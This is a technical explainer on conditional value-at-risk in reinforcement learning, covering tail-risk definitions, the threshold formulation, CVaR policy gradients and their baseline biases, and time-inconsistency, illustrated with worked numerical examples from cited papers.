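# Conditional value-at-risk in reinforcement learning: training for the worst episodes and judging the result after short training

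## What CVaR measures and which horizon is meant

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average outcome over the worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 10% of a bank's trading days or of a robot's attempts to cross a cluttered room. The measure comes from finance, where risk managers use it to estimate how much a portfolio loses when it does badly. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, researchers apply it to systems whose rare failures matter more than their ordinary performance. They train the system to optimize CVaR, constrain CVaR during training, or give bad runs extra weight.

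Training for the worst episodes sometimes leaves the worst runs as bad as before. The meaning of that result depends on what the CVaR figure averages and how much training the system had received when the researcher measured it.

### The terms of reinforcement learning

An agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the learned rule that chooses an action from what the agent observes, and in current work it is usually a neural network. An episode is one run of the task from reset to end, and the return is the total reward over that episode. Two episodes under the same policy rarely have the same return, because the starting position, the surroundings and often the policy's own choices vary at random. A policy therefore has a distribution of returns, and a researcher who wants a single score must choose how to summarize it.

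Safety researchers often count harm separately from reward. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) assign a cost to every step. In their running tasks, the cost is 1 if the simulated robot exceeds a speed limit and 0 otherwise. The episode cost is the sum over all steps, so it can range from 0 to 1,000 in an episode of 1,000 steps. They set a budget of 25 per episode.

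A policy gradient method improves the policy in small steps. After each batch of episodes, the training program adjusts the policy's weights so that actions become more likely if they turned out better than expected and less likely if they turned out worse. A CVaR policy gradient bases this update on the worst episodes of the batch. The expected result comes from a critic, a second learned function that predicts future reward or cost from a state. Critics usually predict discounted totals, in which later steps count for less, whereas Tetteh and Fleming evaluate finished policies on undiscounted totals. A critic's estimate of tail cost is therefore related to the tail cost of complete episodes but is a different quantity.

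### Ninety harmless episodes and ten costly ones

Most safe reinforcement learning methods require only that the mean episode cost stay within a budget. In an example from Tetteh and Fleming, 90 of 100 episodes have a cost of 0 and the other 10 have a cost of 100 each. The mean is 10, which is within the budget of 25, even though one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget. A common training method penalizes cost and increases the penalty weight when the mean exceeds the budget. For this policy it would reduce the weight, because the mean is below the budget.

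Value-at-risk (VaR) and CVaR both describe the bad end of the distribution. Let α be the tail fraction, the share of worst episodes that counts as the tail, so that α = 0.1 means the worst 10%. Write q(u) for the cost quantile at level u: the smallest cost that at least a share u of episodes do not exceed. Then

VaR = q(1 − α)

CVaR = (1/α) × ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1.

VaR is the cost at the edge of the tail, and CVaR is the average cost inside it. In the example, q(u) is 0 up to u = 0.9 and 100 above that, so VaR at α = 0.1 is 0. The integral from 0.9 to 1 is 0.1 × 100 = 10, and dividing by 0.1 gives a CVaR of 100. For a sample of 100 episodes, CVaR at the same α is the average of the ten largest costs.

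Changing the ten bad episodes, while the other ninety stay at 0, brings out the difference between the measures.

| Costs of the ten bad episodes | Mean | VaR (α = 0.1) | CVaR (α = 0.1) | Worst episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| All 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All 20 | 2 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Nine at 10, one at 910 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 910 |

VaR stays at 0 whether the bad episodes cost 20 or 1,000, while CVaR rises with their cost. VaR can also jump after a small change. If an eleventh episode costs 100, VaR goes from 0 to 100 and CVaR stays the same. Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe when its CVaR at α = 0.1 is within the budget. Of the four policies in the table, only the one whose bad episodes cost 20 passes.

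CVaR is an average over the tail, so it does not depend on how the cost is spread within the tail. The last row of the table has the same CVaR as the first, though its worst episode has nine times the cost. CVaR also does not depend on the good episodes. If the ninety harmless episodes had a cost of 20 each and the ten bad ones stayed at 100, the mean would rise to 28, over budget, but CVaR would still be 100. A robot that stands still may also have a cost CVaR of zero, so Tetteh and Fleming compare policies at held return, meaning that the safer policy must still earn a return comparable to the riskier one's.

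### Ties, returns and the two meanings of α

CVaR is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes, which can differ from the average of all costs at or above VaR. In the example, the tail at α = 0.2 is twenty episodes, ten that cost 100 and ten of the ninety that cost 0, so CVaR is 50. VaR is 0 at both α = 0.1 and α = 0.2, so averaging all costs at or above it includes every episode and gives the plain mean, 10. Averaging only the costs strictly above VaR gives 100, which is correct at α = 0.1 but not at α = 0.2.

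When a block of identical costs straddles the tail's edge, only part of it belongs in the tail, and the integral counts only that part. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) illustrates this with six equally likely losses and a tail fraction of 5/12. The tail then holds two and a half losses. The two largest count in full and the third largest counts for half, so their weights in the average are 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. Ties matter more in reinforcement learning than for share prices, because episode costs are often counts and many failed episodes can end with the same return.

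For returns, where high is good, the tail is at the other end:

CVaR of return = (1/α) × ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 0 to α,

where q is now the quantile of the return. If 90 episodes return 50 and 10 return −20, the mean is 43 and the CVaR at α = 0.1 is −20. An improvement in the tail shows up as a fall in the CVaR of cost or a rise in the CVaR of return. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, call this lower-tail average the tail mean. They flip its sign to obtain a loss, under the name expected shortfall, and prove that expected shortfall and CVaR are the same quantity. All of these averages concern the total of a whole episode, which makes them static CVaR; some methods apply a risk measure afresh at every step instead.

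The symbol α has different meanings in different papers. Tetteh and Fleming use it for the tail fraction, as do Acerbi and Tasche. Sarykalin and colleagues use it for the confidence level, which is one minus the tail fraction, so their 0.9 corresponds to a tail fraction of 0.1. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, call the confidence level β, set it at 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99, and use α for the loss threshold. In the example, confusing the tail fraction with the confidence level would change the result from 100, the average over the worst 10%, to about 11, the average over the worst 90%. If setting the symbol to 1 in a paper's formula turns CVaR into the ordinary mean, the symbol is the tail fraction.

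### CVaR as a minimisation over a threshold

The definition of CVaR appears to require VaR first, since the tail has to start somewhere. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a way around this, and much of the later work on optimising CVaR rests on it. Pick any threshold t and compute

F(t) = t + (1/α) × the average of max(0, C − t),

where C is the episode cost. The second term counts only the part of each cost that exceeds the threshold. The smallest value of F over all thresholds is CVaR, and the threshold that achieves it is VaR. If several thresholds achieve it, VaR is the lowest of them.

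Raising t by one unit adds 1 to the first term, but it also takes one unit off the excess of every episode still above t, which lowers the second term by the share of such episodes divided by α. The sum therefore falls as long as more than a fraction α of episodes lie above t, and stops falling when the share reaches α. At that point t is the edge of the tail and the second term is the average excess of the tail episodes over t, so the two terms add up to the average cost in the tail.

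On the 90/10 example with α = 0.1, the factor 1/α is 10:

- At t = 0 the average excess is 10, so F = 0 + 100 = 100.
- At t = 50 the ten bad episodes exceed the threshold by 50 each, the average over all hundred is 5, and F = 50 + 50 = 100.
- At t = 100 nothing exceeds the threshold and F = 100.
- At t = −10 every episode is above the threshold, the average excess is 20, and F = −10 + 200 = 190.
- At t = 120 nothing exceeds the threshold and F = 120.

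The minimum of F is 100, which matches the CVaR found before. F is flat from 0 to 100 because exactly 10% of episodes lie above any threshold in that range, and VaR is the left end of the flat stretch, 0. With α = 0.2, F is no longer flat there. It rises from 50 at t = 0 to 75 at t = 50, so the minimum is 50 and occurs only at t = 0.

The example breaks an assumption of the original paper, which excluded distributions with ties for simplicity. The follow-up paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extends the same minimisation to discrete losses.

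The formula is useful for training because a program can search for the decision and the threshold together. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that minimising F over both gives the same result as minimising CVaR directly. They also replace the expectation with an average over samples, so an algorithm needs only a way to generate outcomes, which a reinforcement learning simulator provides. The threshold becomes one more number to adjust alongside the policy's weights. In their portfolio problem the whole search is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. This is not guaranteed when the policy is a neural network, although the search over the threshold alone remains convex for any fixed policy. For returns rather than losses, CVaR is the largest value, over thresholds t, of t minus 1/α times the average of max(0, t − R), where R is the return.

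### Why CVaR displaced VaR and variance

The theoretical case for CVaR goes back to *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999), which lists four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have and calls a measure with all four coherent. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) applies these properties to robots by imagining a certification agency that requires each robot's owner to pay a deposit large enough to cover the harm the robot might do. The deposit is the measure of risk, and coherence requires the following.

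- Monotonicity: if one robot never costs more than another, whatever happens, its deposit is no larger.
- Translation invariance: a certain extra charge raises the deposit by exactly that charge.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- Subadditivity: the deposit for two robots together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits.

VaR violates subadditivity, since the VaR of a combined cost can exceed the sum of the separate VaRs. Suppose two independent robots each have an 8% chance of incurring a cost of 100 and otherwise cost nothing. At α = 0.1 the VaR of each is 0, because fewer than 10% of its episodes incur a cost. The chance that at least one robot incurs a cost is about 15%, so the VaR of the pair is 100. CVaR is 80 for each robot and about 106 for the pair, which is below the sum of 160. Acerbi and Tasche prove that CVaR is coherent for any distribution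 with a finite tail average, provided the definition treats ties correctly.

Variance fails in a different way, because it counts unusually good episodes against a policy as well as bad ones. A traditional safety margin is the mean cost plus some multiple of the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. In *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Rockafellar (2007) points out that this sum violates monotonicity, meaning that it can give one policy a worse score than another even though the first never costs more. Suppose policy A costs 100 in every episode, while policy B costs 100 in 90% of episodes and nothing in the rest. With a multiple of one, A scores 100, but B scores 120 because its mean is 90 and its standard deviation is 30.

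The mean and the single worst case are also coherent, so coherence alone does not justify choosing CVaR over them. Majumdar and Pavone reject the mean because they doubt a passenger would accept a car that avoids crashing on average, and they reject the worst case because a car that must never crash would never leave the garage. CVaR covers the range between the two, equalling the mean at α = 1 and approaching the worst case as α shrinks towards 0. According to Majumdar and Pavone, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR in its 2014 guidelines on market risk.

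It is unclear how much subadditivity matters for a single agent learning a single task, because it is mainly about combining risks, and a bank combines far more of them than a simulated robot does. The stronger reasons to prefer CVaR in reinforcement learning are that it changes with the severity of failures and that the threshold formula makes it practical to optimise. However, Sarykalin and colleagues note that VaR estimates are statistically more stable, because a few extreme losses, which a small sample captures poorly, do not affect them. CVaR's sensitivity to those losses makes it informative about rare disasters but harder to estimate from few episodes.

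### Three quantities that go by the name of horizon

Researchers use "horizon" for at least three quantities, so a claim that CVaR training had no effect "at this horizon" can refer to any of them.

"Horizon" in its usual technical sense means episode length, the number of steps in one episode. When Tetteh and Fleming write of a 1,000-step horizon, they mean that an episode ends after at most 1,000 steps. A longer episode leaves more time for cost to build up, so tail costs from 400-step and 1,000-step versions of a task are not comparable.

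The training horizon is the number of training episodes or updates completed when the researcher takes the results. Tetteh and Fleming train most of their policies for a million steps, which is at least a thousand episodes. Silva (2026), in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, trains agents to defend a simulated company network. The main comparison uses 200 episodes of 500 steps for each seed, or 100,000 steps per run, a tenth of Tetteh and Fleming's figure. (A seed is the random starting number of a training run; different seeds give independent runs.) If the tail is unchanged after a short training horizon, the policy may have learned too little by then, and a longer run of the same method might have changed it.

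The evaluation sample is the number of episodes used to compute the reported statistic. Tetteh and Fleming run each finished policy for 100 fresh episodes, which leaves ten in the tail at α = 0.1. When the evaluation sample is small, one or two unlucky episodes may shift the CVaR estimate by more than the training did.

A "short reporting horizon" here means a short training horizon, with results reported after few training episodes. Episode length and the number of evaluation episodes are separate quantities. Silva's agents train for only 200 episodes, but each episode lasts 500 steps. Evaluating such a policy on ten thousand episodes would measure its performance precisely, but would not change how little it had trained.

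## How a policy is trained on its worst episodes

Rockafellar and Uryasev's threshold formula was built for an investor whose choices do not affect the distribution of share prices. A reinforcement learning policy changes its own distribution of outcomes, because different actions lead to different episodes. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015) showed how to improve CVaR in that case in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*. Their estimator remains the usual starting point, and Luo and Delage (2026) still build on it in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*. The derivation fixes a number that ordinary training leaves free, and choosing it wrongly can make the policy's failures more likely.

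The formulas below are for returns, where the tail is the low end and training tries to raise CVaR.

### The ordinary gradient and its free baseline

Let θ stand for the policy's weights and R for the return of an episode. The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, lists how fast the quantity changes with each weight, and a small step along it raises the quantity. For each episode the training program computes a score

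S = the sum over all steps of ∇ log π(action taken),

where π is the probability that the policy gave to that action in that situation. Moving the weights along S makes the episode more likely. The rules of the environment do not appear in S because they do not depend on θ, so the program needs no model of them.

With E for the average over all episodes under the current policy, the ordinary policy gradient is

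∇E[R] = E[(R − b) × S].

When the update uses all episodes, the baseline b can be any constant. Probabilities sum to 1 whatever the weights are, so making some episodes more likely makes others less likely, and the average score is zero. A well-chosen baseline, such as the average return, therefore makes the estimate less noisy without changing its expected value. But the scores need not average zero over the tail alone, so the choice of baseline can change the direction of an update that uses only those episodes.

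### Differentiating an average whose edge moves

Let f(r) be the probability density of the return and VaR its quantile at level α. Then

CVaR = (1/α) × ∫ r f(r) dr, with r running from the lowest return up to VaR.

A change in θ alters the density inside the tail, and it also moves the tail's upper edge. Differentiating with both effects gives

∇CVaR = (1/α) × [ ∫ r ∇f(r) dr + VaR × f(VaR) × ∇VaR ].

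The edge term is awkward, since it needs the density at one point and the slope of a quantile, and both are hard to estimate from samples. But the tail holds a fraction α of episodes by definition, so the integral of f over the tail equals α for every θ and its derivative is zero:

∫ ∇f(r) dr + f(VaR) × ∇VaR = 0.

If a change in the policy pushes more probability below the current VaR, the edge has to move down until the tail holds α again. This equation lets us replace f(VaR) × ∇VaR in the CVaR gradient with −∫ ∇f(r) dr, and the awkward quantities disappear:

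∇CVaR = (1/α) × ∫ (r − VaR) ∇f(r) dr.

Since ∇f equals f × ∇log f, the integral is an average over episodes. For whole episodes the score S takes the place of ∇log f. Writing E_tail for the average over the worst fraction α of episodes,

∇CVaR = E_tail[(R − VaR) × S].

This is the ordinary gradient computed on the tail, with VaR as the baseline and no freedom to choose another.

The threshold formula gives the same result more quickly. Its slope with respect to the threshold is zero at the best threshold, which is VaR, so the program can hold the threshold fixed there while differentiating. Luo and Delage also note this approach.

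The factor R − VaR is negative for episodes inside the tail and zero for an episode exactly at its edge. The update therefore never directly makes an episode more likely. It makes tail episodes less likely in proportion to how far their returns fall short of VaR, and better behaviour becomes more likely only as a result.

### The batch algorithm

In practice nobody knows the true VaR, so the algorithm estimates it from the same batch that supplies the gradient.

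1. Run N episodes with the current policy and record each return R and score S.
2. Sort the returns from worst to best. The return at position αN, rounded up, is the empirical VaR, v.
3. Keep the episodes whose return is at or below v.
4. Multiply each kept score by (R − v)/(αN) and add up the results.
5. Move the policy's weights a small step along the sum, then start again with a new batch.

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor prove that the estimate is consistent, which means it converges to the true gradient as N grows. For finite N it is biased, so its average over many batches differs from the true gradient. The bias is at most of order N^(−1/2), so halving the bound takes four times as many episodes.

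The proof splits the bias into two parts. The first comes from episodes that land on the wrong side of the tail's edge. Their factors are close to zero, so this part shrinks faster than N^(−1/2). The second comes from subtracting v instead of VaR from every tail return, and the typical distance between v and VaR is of order N^(−1/2). The bound uses the size of that distance but ignores its sign, so the actual bias may well shrink faster. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) restates both results for the gap between the mean and CVaR, using the same estimator.

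The convergence theorem for the whole training run also requires the bias to fade as training goes on, so the batches have to grow without limit, though slowly. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor give an example in which the step size at update i is 1/i and the batch size is (log i)^4, which comes to about 450 episodes at the hundredth update and 2,300 at the thousandth. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014) has the same requirement for methods that use CVaR as a constraint. Experiments usually keep the batch size fixed, in which case the theorem does not apply.

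Apart from any bias, the gradient estimate is also noisy. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) show that, under their regularity assumptions, the variance of the estimate relative to the squared size of the gradient scales as 1/(αN) for a batch of N episodes. Moving from α = 0.5 to α = 0.05 therefore takes about ten times as many episodes per update for the same relative precision.

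### A batch of eight episodes

Suppose that a batch has these eight returns, already sorted:

−40, −10, 5, 12, 20, 26, 31, 36.

At α = 0.25, αN is 2, so the empirical VaR is the second-lowest return, −10. The batch's CVaR is the average of the two returns in the tail, −40 and −10, which is −25. The episode at −40 has a factor of (−40 + 10)/2 = −15, and the episode at −10 has a factor of (−10 + 10)/2 = 0. So only one of the eight episodes affects the update, although two determine the CVaR.

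At α = 0.1, αN is 0.8, which rounds up to 1. The empirical VaR is now the lowest return, −40, and the tail contains only the episode with that return. Its factor is (−40 + 40)/0.8 = 0, so the estimated gradient is zero, and it would be zero however low the worst return was.

Averaging over more batches of the same size does not help, because each one gives zero. This is the most extreme case of the bias. With the sorting rule, the number of episodes that affect an update is at most αN rounded up, minus one. A batch of ten or fewer therefore does not change the policy at α = 0.1, nor does a batch of twenty or fewer at α = 0.05. Luo and Delage collect 20 episodes per update in their experiments. In their maze task, where α is 0.1, the sorting rule would leave at most one episode with a non-zero factor.

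The exact zero depends on the quantile rule. A common default in numerical software interpolates between neighbouring returns, which at α = 0.1 would put the empirical VaR at −19 and give the worst episode a factor of about −26. That estimator has a different bias, but it does update the policy. Working out how many episodes drove a published experiment's updates therefore requires knowing the code's quantile rule as well as the tail fraction and batch size. *RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies a related lower-tail objective to language models that train on problems with checkable answers. It keeps a running estimate of the quantile across batches, so the threshold does not have to be one of the current batch's results.

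A large batch can also give a zero gradient if all the returns in the tail are the same. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) calls a stretch of identical worst returns a tail barrier.

### Producing bad episodes on purpose

A small α leaves few useful episodes in each batch, so importance sampling makes bad episodes more common during training. The program draws episodes from an altered distribution and multiplies each one's contribution by the ratio of its original probability to its altered probability. An episode made five times as common counts one fifth as much. This correction leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The program must also use these ratios to estimate VaR, going up the sorted list until the weighted share of episodes reaches α.

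Greenberg and colleagues prove that if the program could sample only from the tail and had an accurate estimate of VaR, the variance of the gradient estimate would fall to at most α times its former value, which is a twentieth when α = 0.05.

It is hard to alter a simulator so that whole episodes go badly, because it chooses only one next state at a time. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor multiply the probability of each possible next state by exp(−ωV), where V is a critic's estimate of the future return from that state, and then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. A larger ω makes states with low estimated returns more likely. This works only in a simulator whose transition probabilities the researcher can change, which rules out most physical systems.

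In a test on Tetris with α = 0.01 and 200 games per update, the plain algorithm had two games in the tail. One of them set the empirical VaR, so a single game drove each update. Importance sampling more than doubled the speed of convergence.

Two later papers address the same shortage of tail episodes. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) samples a language model's low-reward outputs more often, and *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) fits an extreme-value distribution to the losses above a high threshold.

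### CVaR as a worst-case weighting

CVaR training is often described as reweighting episodes, and CVaR can be written exactly as a reweighted average. Suppose each episode gets a nonnegative weight, the weights average 1, and no weight exceeds 1/α. CVaR is the largest weighted average cost that any such weighting can produce. Mathematicians call this the dual form.

The weighted average cost is largest when the costliest episode gets as much weight as the cap allows, then the next costliest, and so on until the weight runs out. With a cap of 1/α, the weight runs out after the costliest fraction α of episodes.

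In the earlier example, 90 episodes have a cost of 0 and 10 have a cost of 100. The weights total 100, and the cap keeps them from concentrating on the single worst episode. At α = 0.1 the cap is 10, so the ten bad episodes get a weight of 10 each, the others get 0, and the weighted average cost is 100. At α = 0.2 the cap is 5, so the bad episodes can take only 50 of the total weight. The other 50 has to go to episodes with zero cost, which lowers the weighted average to 50. Both averages match the CVaR found before.

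Tamar, Chow and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*, derive the CVaR gradient from this form. The rule that the weights average 1 refers to the probabilities of episodes under the current policy. When θ changes, those probabilities change too, and weights that stayed fixed would no longer average exactly 1. The calculation has to put a price on the discrepancy. Every episode worse than VaR already has the maximum weight, so any extra weight would go to an episode at the edge of the tail, where the cost is VaR. The price is therefore VaR. For costs C and weights w the gradient comes out as

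∇CVaR = E[w × (C − VaR) × S],

which is the earlier formula with costs in place of returns. This proof is shorter than the one through the moving edge. It also covers discrete outcomes, which the original proof excluded, and it extends to every other coherent risk measure once the set of allowed weights changes.

So correct reweighting requires both multiplying by the weight and subtracting VaR. A program that only multiplies treats the weights as constants that don't depend on the policy.

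### Averaging over the worst episodes is a different update

The obvious shortcut is to throw away the good episodes and run an ordinary policy update on the rest. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, do this for simulated robots, and *Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization* (2019) does it for policies made of reusable sub-policies. An ordinary update uses some baseline b, and b is usually not VaR. Since R − b equals (R − VaR) + (VaR − b),

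E_tail[(R − b) × S] = ∇CVaR + (VaR − b) × E_tail[S].

The average score over the tail is 1/α times the gradient of the probability that an episode lands in the tail, with the tail's edge held where it is now. Hence

shortcut update = ∇CVaR + ((VaR − b)/α) × ∇Pr(R ≤ c), with c fixed at the current VaR.

The extra term is zero if the baseline b equals VaR, or if the policy doesn't affect how often returns fall below the current VaR. Otherwise, when b is above VaR, the factor VaR − b is negative and the update also tends to make returns below the current VaR rarer, and when b is below VaR, the update tends to make them more common.

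The batch of eight shows both cases. At α = 0.25 the factors on the two tail episodes are as follows.

| Baseline | Factor on the −40 episode | Factor on the −10 episode |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical VaR, −10 (correct) | −15 | 0 |
| Mean of the whole batch, 10 | −25 | −10 |
| Zero | −20 | −5 |
| Average of the tail, −25 | −7.5 | +7.5 |
| Zero, after adding 100 to every return | +30 | +45 |

Adding 100 to every return doesn't change which policy is best, and the correct factors stay at −15 and 0. But without a baseline, the shortcut now gives both tail episodes positive factors, which makes the two worst episodes of the batch more likely.

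Tamar, Glassner and Mannor show that the error has no upper limit. In their example, the return follows a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 1, and α is 0.5. Raising θ by one unit raises CVaR by one unit, so the true gradient is 1. With a baseline of zero, the shortcut gives 1 − 0.80θ. This is negative when θ exceeds about 1.25, so training would then drive the returns down. At θ = 5 it is about −3. (The signs in their supplement are reversed, which places the failure at negative values of θ.) With the tail average as the baseline, the shortcut gives 0.36 for every θ, which has the correct sign but is about a third of the true gradient.

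#### When the extra term helps

A baseline above VaR can be useful, especially when the correct gradient estimate is zero, as it was for the batch of eight at α = 0.1. With the batch mean as the baseline, the worst episode in that batch has a factor of (−40 − 10)/0.8 = −62.5, so the policy learns to avoid it. A baseline above VaR also helps when most attempts at a task fail with the same return. The CVaR gradient is then zero, but the extra term still makes failure less likely, provided that some episodes in the batch succeed and raise the mean above the return of the failures.

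The equation for the moving edge shows the benefit more formally, since ∇Pr(R ≤ c) equals −f(VaR) × ∇VaR. When b is above VaR, the shortcut adds a positive multiple of the VaR gradient to the CVaR gradient. Luo and Delage add quantile gradients to the CVaR gradient deliberately and find that the policy learns faster. Their result is encouraging for the shortcut but does not prove that it works, because their method differs. They average over all quantiles in the tail and estimate the added part with a critic that learns from every episode.

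#### When it harms

A baseline below VaR is clearly harmful, and so is omitting the baseline when VaR is positive, since that is equivalent to setting it to zero. A baseline far above VaR is less obviously harmful, but it hides differences in severity. If VaR is 10, the correct factors for tail returns of 0 and −90 are in the ratio 10 to 100. With a baseline of 1,000, the ratio is 1,000 to 1,090, so a mild failure and a severe one count almost equally.

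Such an update can make failures rarer but worse. Suppose 10 of 100 episodes return −20 and the rest return 50. A change in the policy then leaves only 5 bad episodes, but each returns −100. The share of episodes at or below −20 has halved, but CVaR at α = 0.1 has dropped from −20 to −25, because the worst 10 episodes now consist of five that return −100 and five that return 50. An update dominated by the extra term would move the policy in this direction.

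The shortcut also has a different stationary point. At a policy where the CVaR gradient is zero, the extra term is generally not zero, so training keeps changing the policy.

#### What happened with a simulated hopper

Of these papers, the one by Rajeswaran and colleagues tests the shortcut in the most detail. They trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward while its mass, friction and other physical properties varied between episodes. They updated each policy 200 times, running 240 episodes for each update. The first 100 updates used all the episodes, because starting with only the worst ones made learning unstable, and the last 100 used only the worst fraction.

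| Share of episodes used in the last 100 updates | Mean return | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| Worst 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| Worst 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

Training on the worst 10% of episodes more than doubled the 10th percentile of return and lowered the mean by 5%. But the 10th percentile is VaR at α = 0.1, not CVaR, and the 5th percentile improved much less, so CVaR probably improved less than the 10th percentile did.

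Rajeswaran and colleagues used a baseline that was a simple function of the robot's situation, fitted to the tail episodes only. If it behaved roughly like the tail average, it lay below VaR and the extra term had the unfavourable sign. The training still worked, which fits the normal-distribution example, where a tail-average baseline weakens the update without reversing it. When they removed the baseline, performance collapsed between updates 100 and 200. The formula predicts this collapse, because hopping returns are large and positive, so a baseline of zero is far below VaR. This may not be the whole explanation, since their ordinary training on all episodes also did badly without a baseline, and there the only cause is noise.

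### Tetris in 2015

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor were the first to demonstrate the CVaR policy gradient in reinforcement learning, using the game Tetris. Their policy was a formula with one adjustable weight for each hand-designed feature of the board, and it used no neural network. Other methods already cleared more lines, the usual measure of performance in Tetris.

The researchers changed the scoring so that playing safely would conflict with aiming for a high score. Clearing one, two, three or four lines at once earned 1, 4, 8 or 16 points, and a game ended after at most 1,000 steps. A player could clear single lines safely or build up the board and wait for a piece that clears four. The researchers set α to 0.05 and played 1,000 games per update, so the worst 50 games form the tail, and at most 49 of them have a non-zero factor.

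Both the CVaR method and the ordinary method started from a competent player trained with several rounds of ordinary policy gradient, and continued until each had roughly converged. The CVaR policy ended with a lower average score but a higher CVaR than the ordinary one. Over 10,000 games with each final policy, the CVaR policy had visibly fewer very low scores. The results appear as curves and a histogram, without a table of scores, so the size of the improvement is hard to state.

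The learned weights help show whether the CVaR policy had become cautious for a sensible reason. Its weights differed most from the ordinary policy's for wells, which are empty stretches of a column with filled cells on both sides. A deep well is useful if the right piece arrives, but the board rises dangerously if it doesn't. The CVaR policy avoided moves that dig deep wells more than the ordinary policy did.

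Conditions in the Tetris experiment favoured the method. Because of the warm start, even the bad games had a range of scores, so the policy could learn from the differences between them. Each update also drew on about fifty bad games. Silva's training runs lasted 200 episodes each, a fifth of the number of games used for one update in Tetris.

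## Applying CVaR step by step, and the effect of episode length

The CVaR policy gradient can't be computed until an episode ends, because only then is it clear whether the episode was a bad one. Most reinforcement learning methods use a critic that corrects its prediction of the future return after every step, so an episode of 500 steps supplies 500 corrections. These extra corrections would be useful for CVaR because tail episodes are scarce, but computing CVaR from the critic's predictions and taking the action with the best CVaR at each step does not in general optimise static CVaR. Some of the proposed fixes don't either.

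### Why the best action depends on the running total

Step-by-step learning works for the mean because the expected return from a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus the expected return from the state that follows. This is the Bellman equation. Past rewards add the same constant to every option, so they don't affect which action has the highest expected return. They can affect which action is best for CVaR, because an episode's total return, including past rewards, determines whether it falls in the tail.

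An example task has two steps, with α = 0.5. The first step gives a reward of 0 or 20 with equal probability and leads to the same state either way. The agent then either stops, which gives a reward of 0, or gambles, which gives a reward of 20 or −10 with equal probability.

| After earning 0 | After earning 20 | Four equally likely returns | CVaR (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | 0, 0, 20, 20 | 0 |
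| Stop | Gamble | 0, 0, 10, 40 | 0 |
| Gamble | Gamble | −10, 10, 20, 40 | 0 |
| Gamble | Stop | −10, 20, 20, 20 | 5 |

The best policy gambles if the first step earned nothing and stops if it earned 20. An episode that has earned nothing is already in the tail, where CVaR is an ordinary average, so a gamble that gains 5 on average raises it. After the agent has earned 20, a loss would move an otherwise good episode into the tail. If the first step had earned 100 instead of 20, the agent could gamble without lowering CVaR, because the episode would stay outside the tail even after a loss.

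The gamble on its own has a CVaR of −10, so an agent that picks the best CVaR at the second step always stops and ends up with a CVaR of 0. A policy that observes only the state cannot do better, even if it chooses at random. The CVaR policy gradient has the right objective, but training cannot lift the CVaR above 0 here unless the policy's input includes the running total. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* that most CVaR policy gradient methods search only among policies without that input.

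Researchers call static CVaR time-inconsistent because a plan that is optimal at the start can look wrong partway through. *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011) gives a related example. Half of the episodes run into an unavoidable cost, and in the other half the agent can either incur no cost or incur a smaller one for no benefit. At α = 0.5 both plans have the same CVaR, because the episodes with the unavoidable cost already fill the tail. Judged from the later state alone, incurring the smaller cost is clearly worse.

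### Adding the running total to the state

Bäuerle and Ott's solution starts from the threshold formula, in which CVaR is the largest value over t of t − (1/α) × the average of max(0, t − R). They first fix t and look for the policy with the smallest average shortfall below it, then search over t. For a fixed t, finding the policy is an ordinary problem of minimizing an average, provided that the state includes m, the amount the episode still has to earn to reach t. The value of m starts at t and falls by r after a reward of r. (With a discount factor γ, it becomes (m − r)/γ.) The agent receives a penalty of max(0, m) when the episode ends.

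In the two-step task, set t = 20. An agent that has earned nothing has m = 20. Stopping leaves a shortfall of 20. Gambling leaves 0 or 30, an average of 15, so the agent gambles. An agent that has earned 20 has m = 0 and stops. The average shortfall over all episodes is 7.5, which gives 20 − 7.5/0.5 = 5, the CVaR of the best policy.

The search over t is harder than it was for a fixed policy. With the best policy at each threshold, the formula gives 0 for every t between 0 and 10, 5 at t = 20, and −5 at t = 30. A local search that starts at t = 5 can't tell which direction to move, because the values around it are all 0. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) describes an alternating scheme that finds the best policy for the current t, resets t to that policy's VaR, and repeats. In the two-step task, this scheme can get stuck at t = 0, where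 the agent stops after earning nothing and the VaR of the resulting returns is 0, so t stays at 0.

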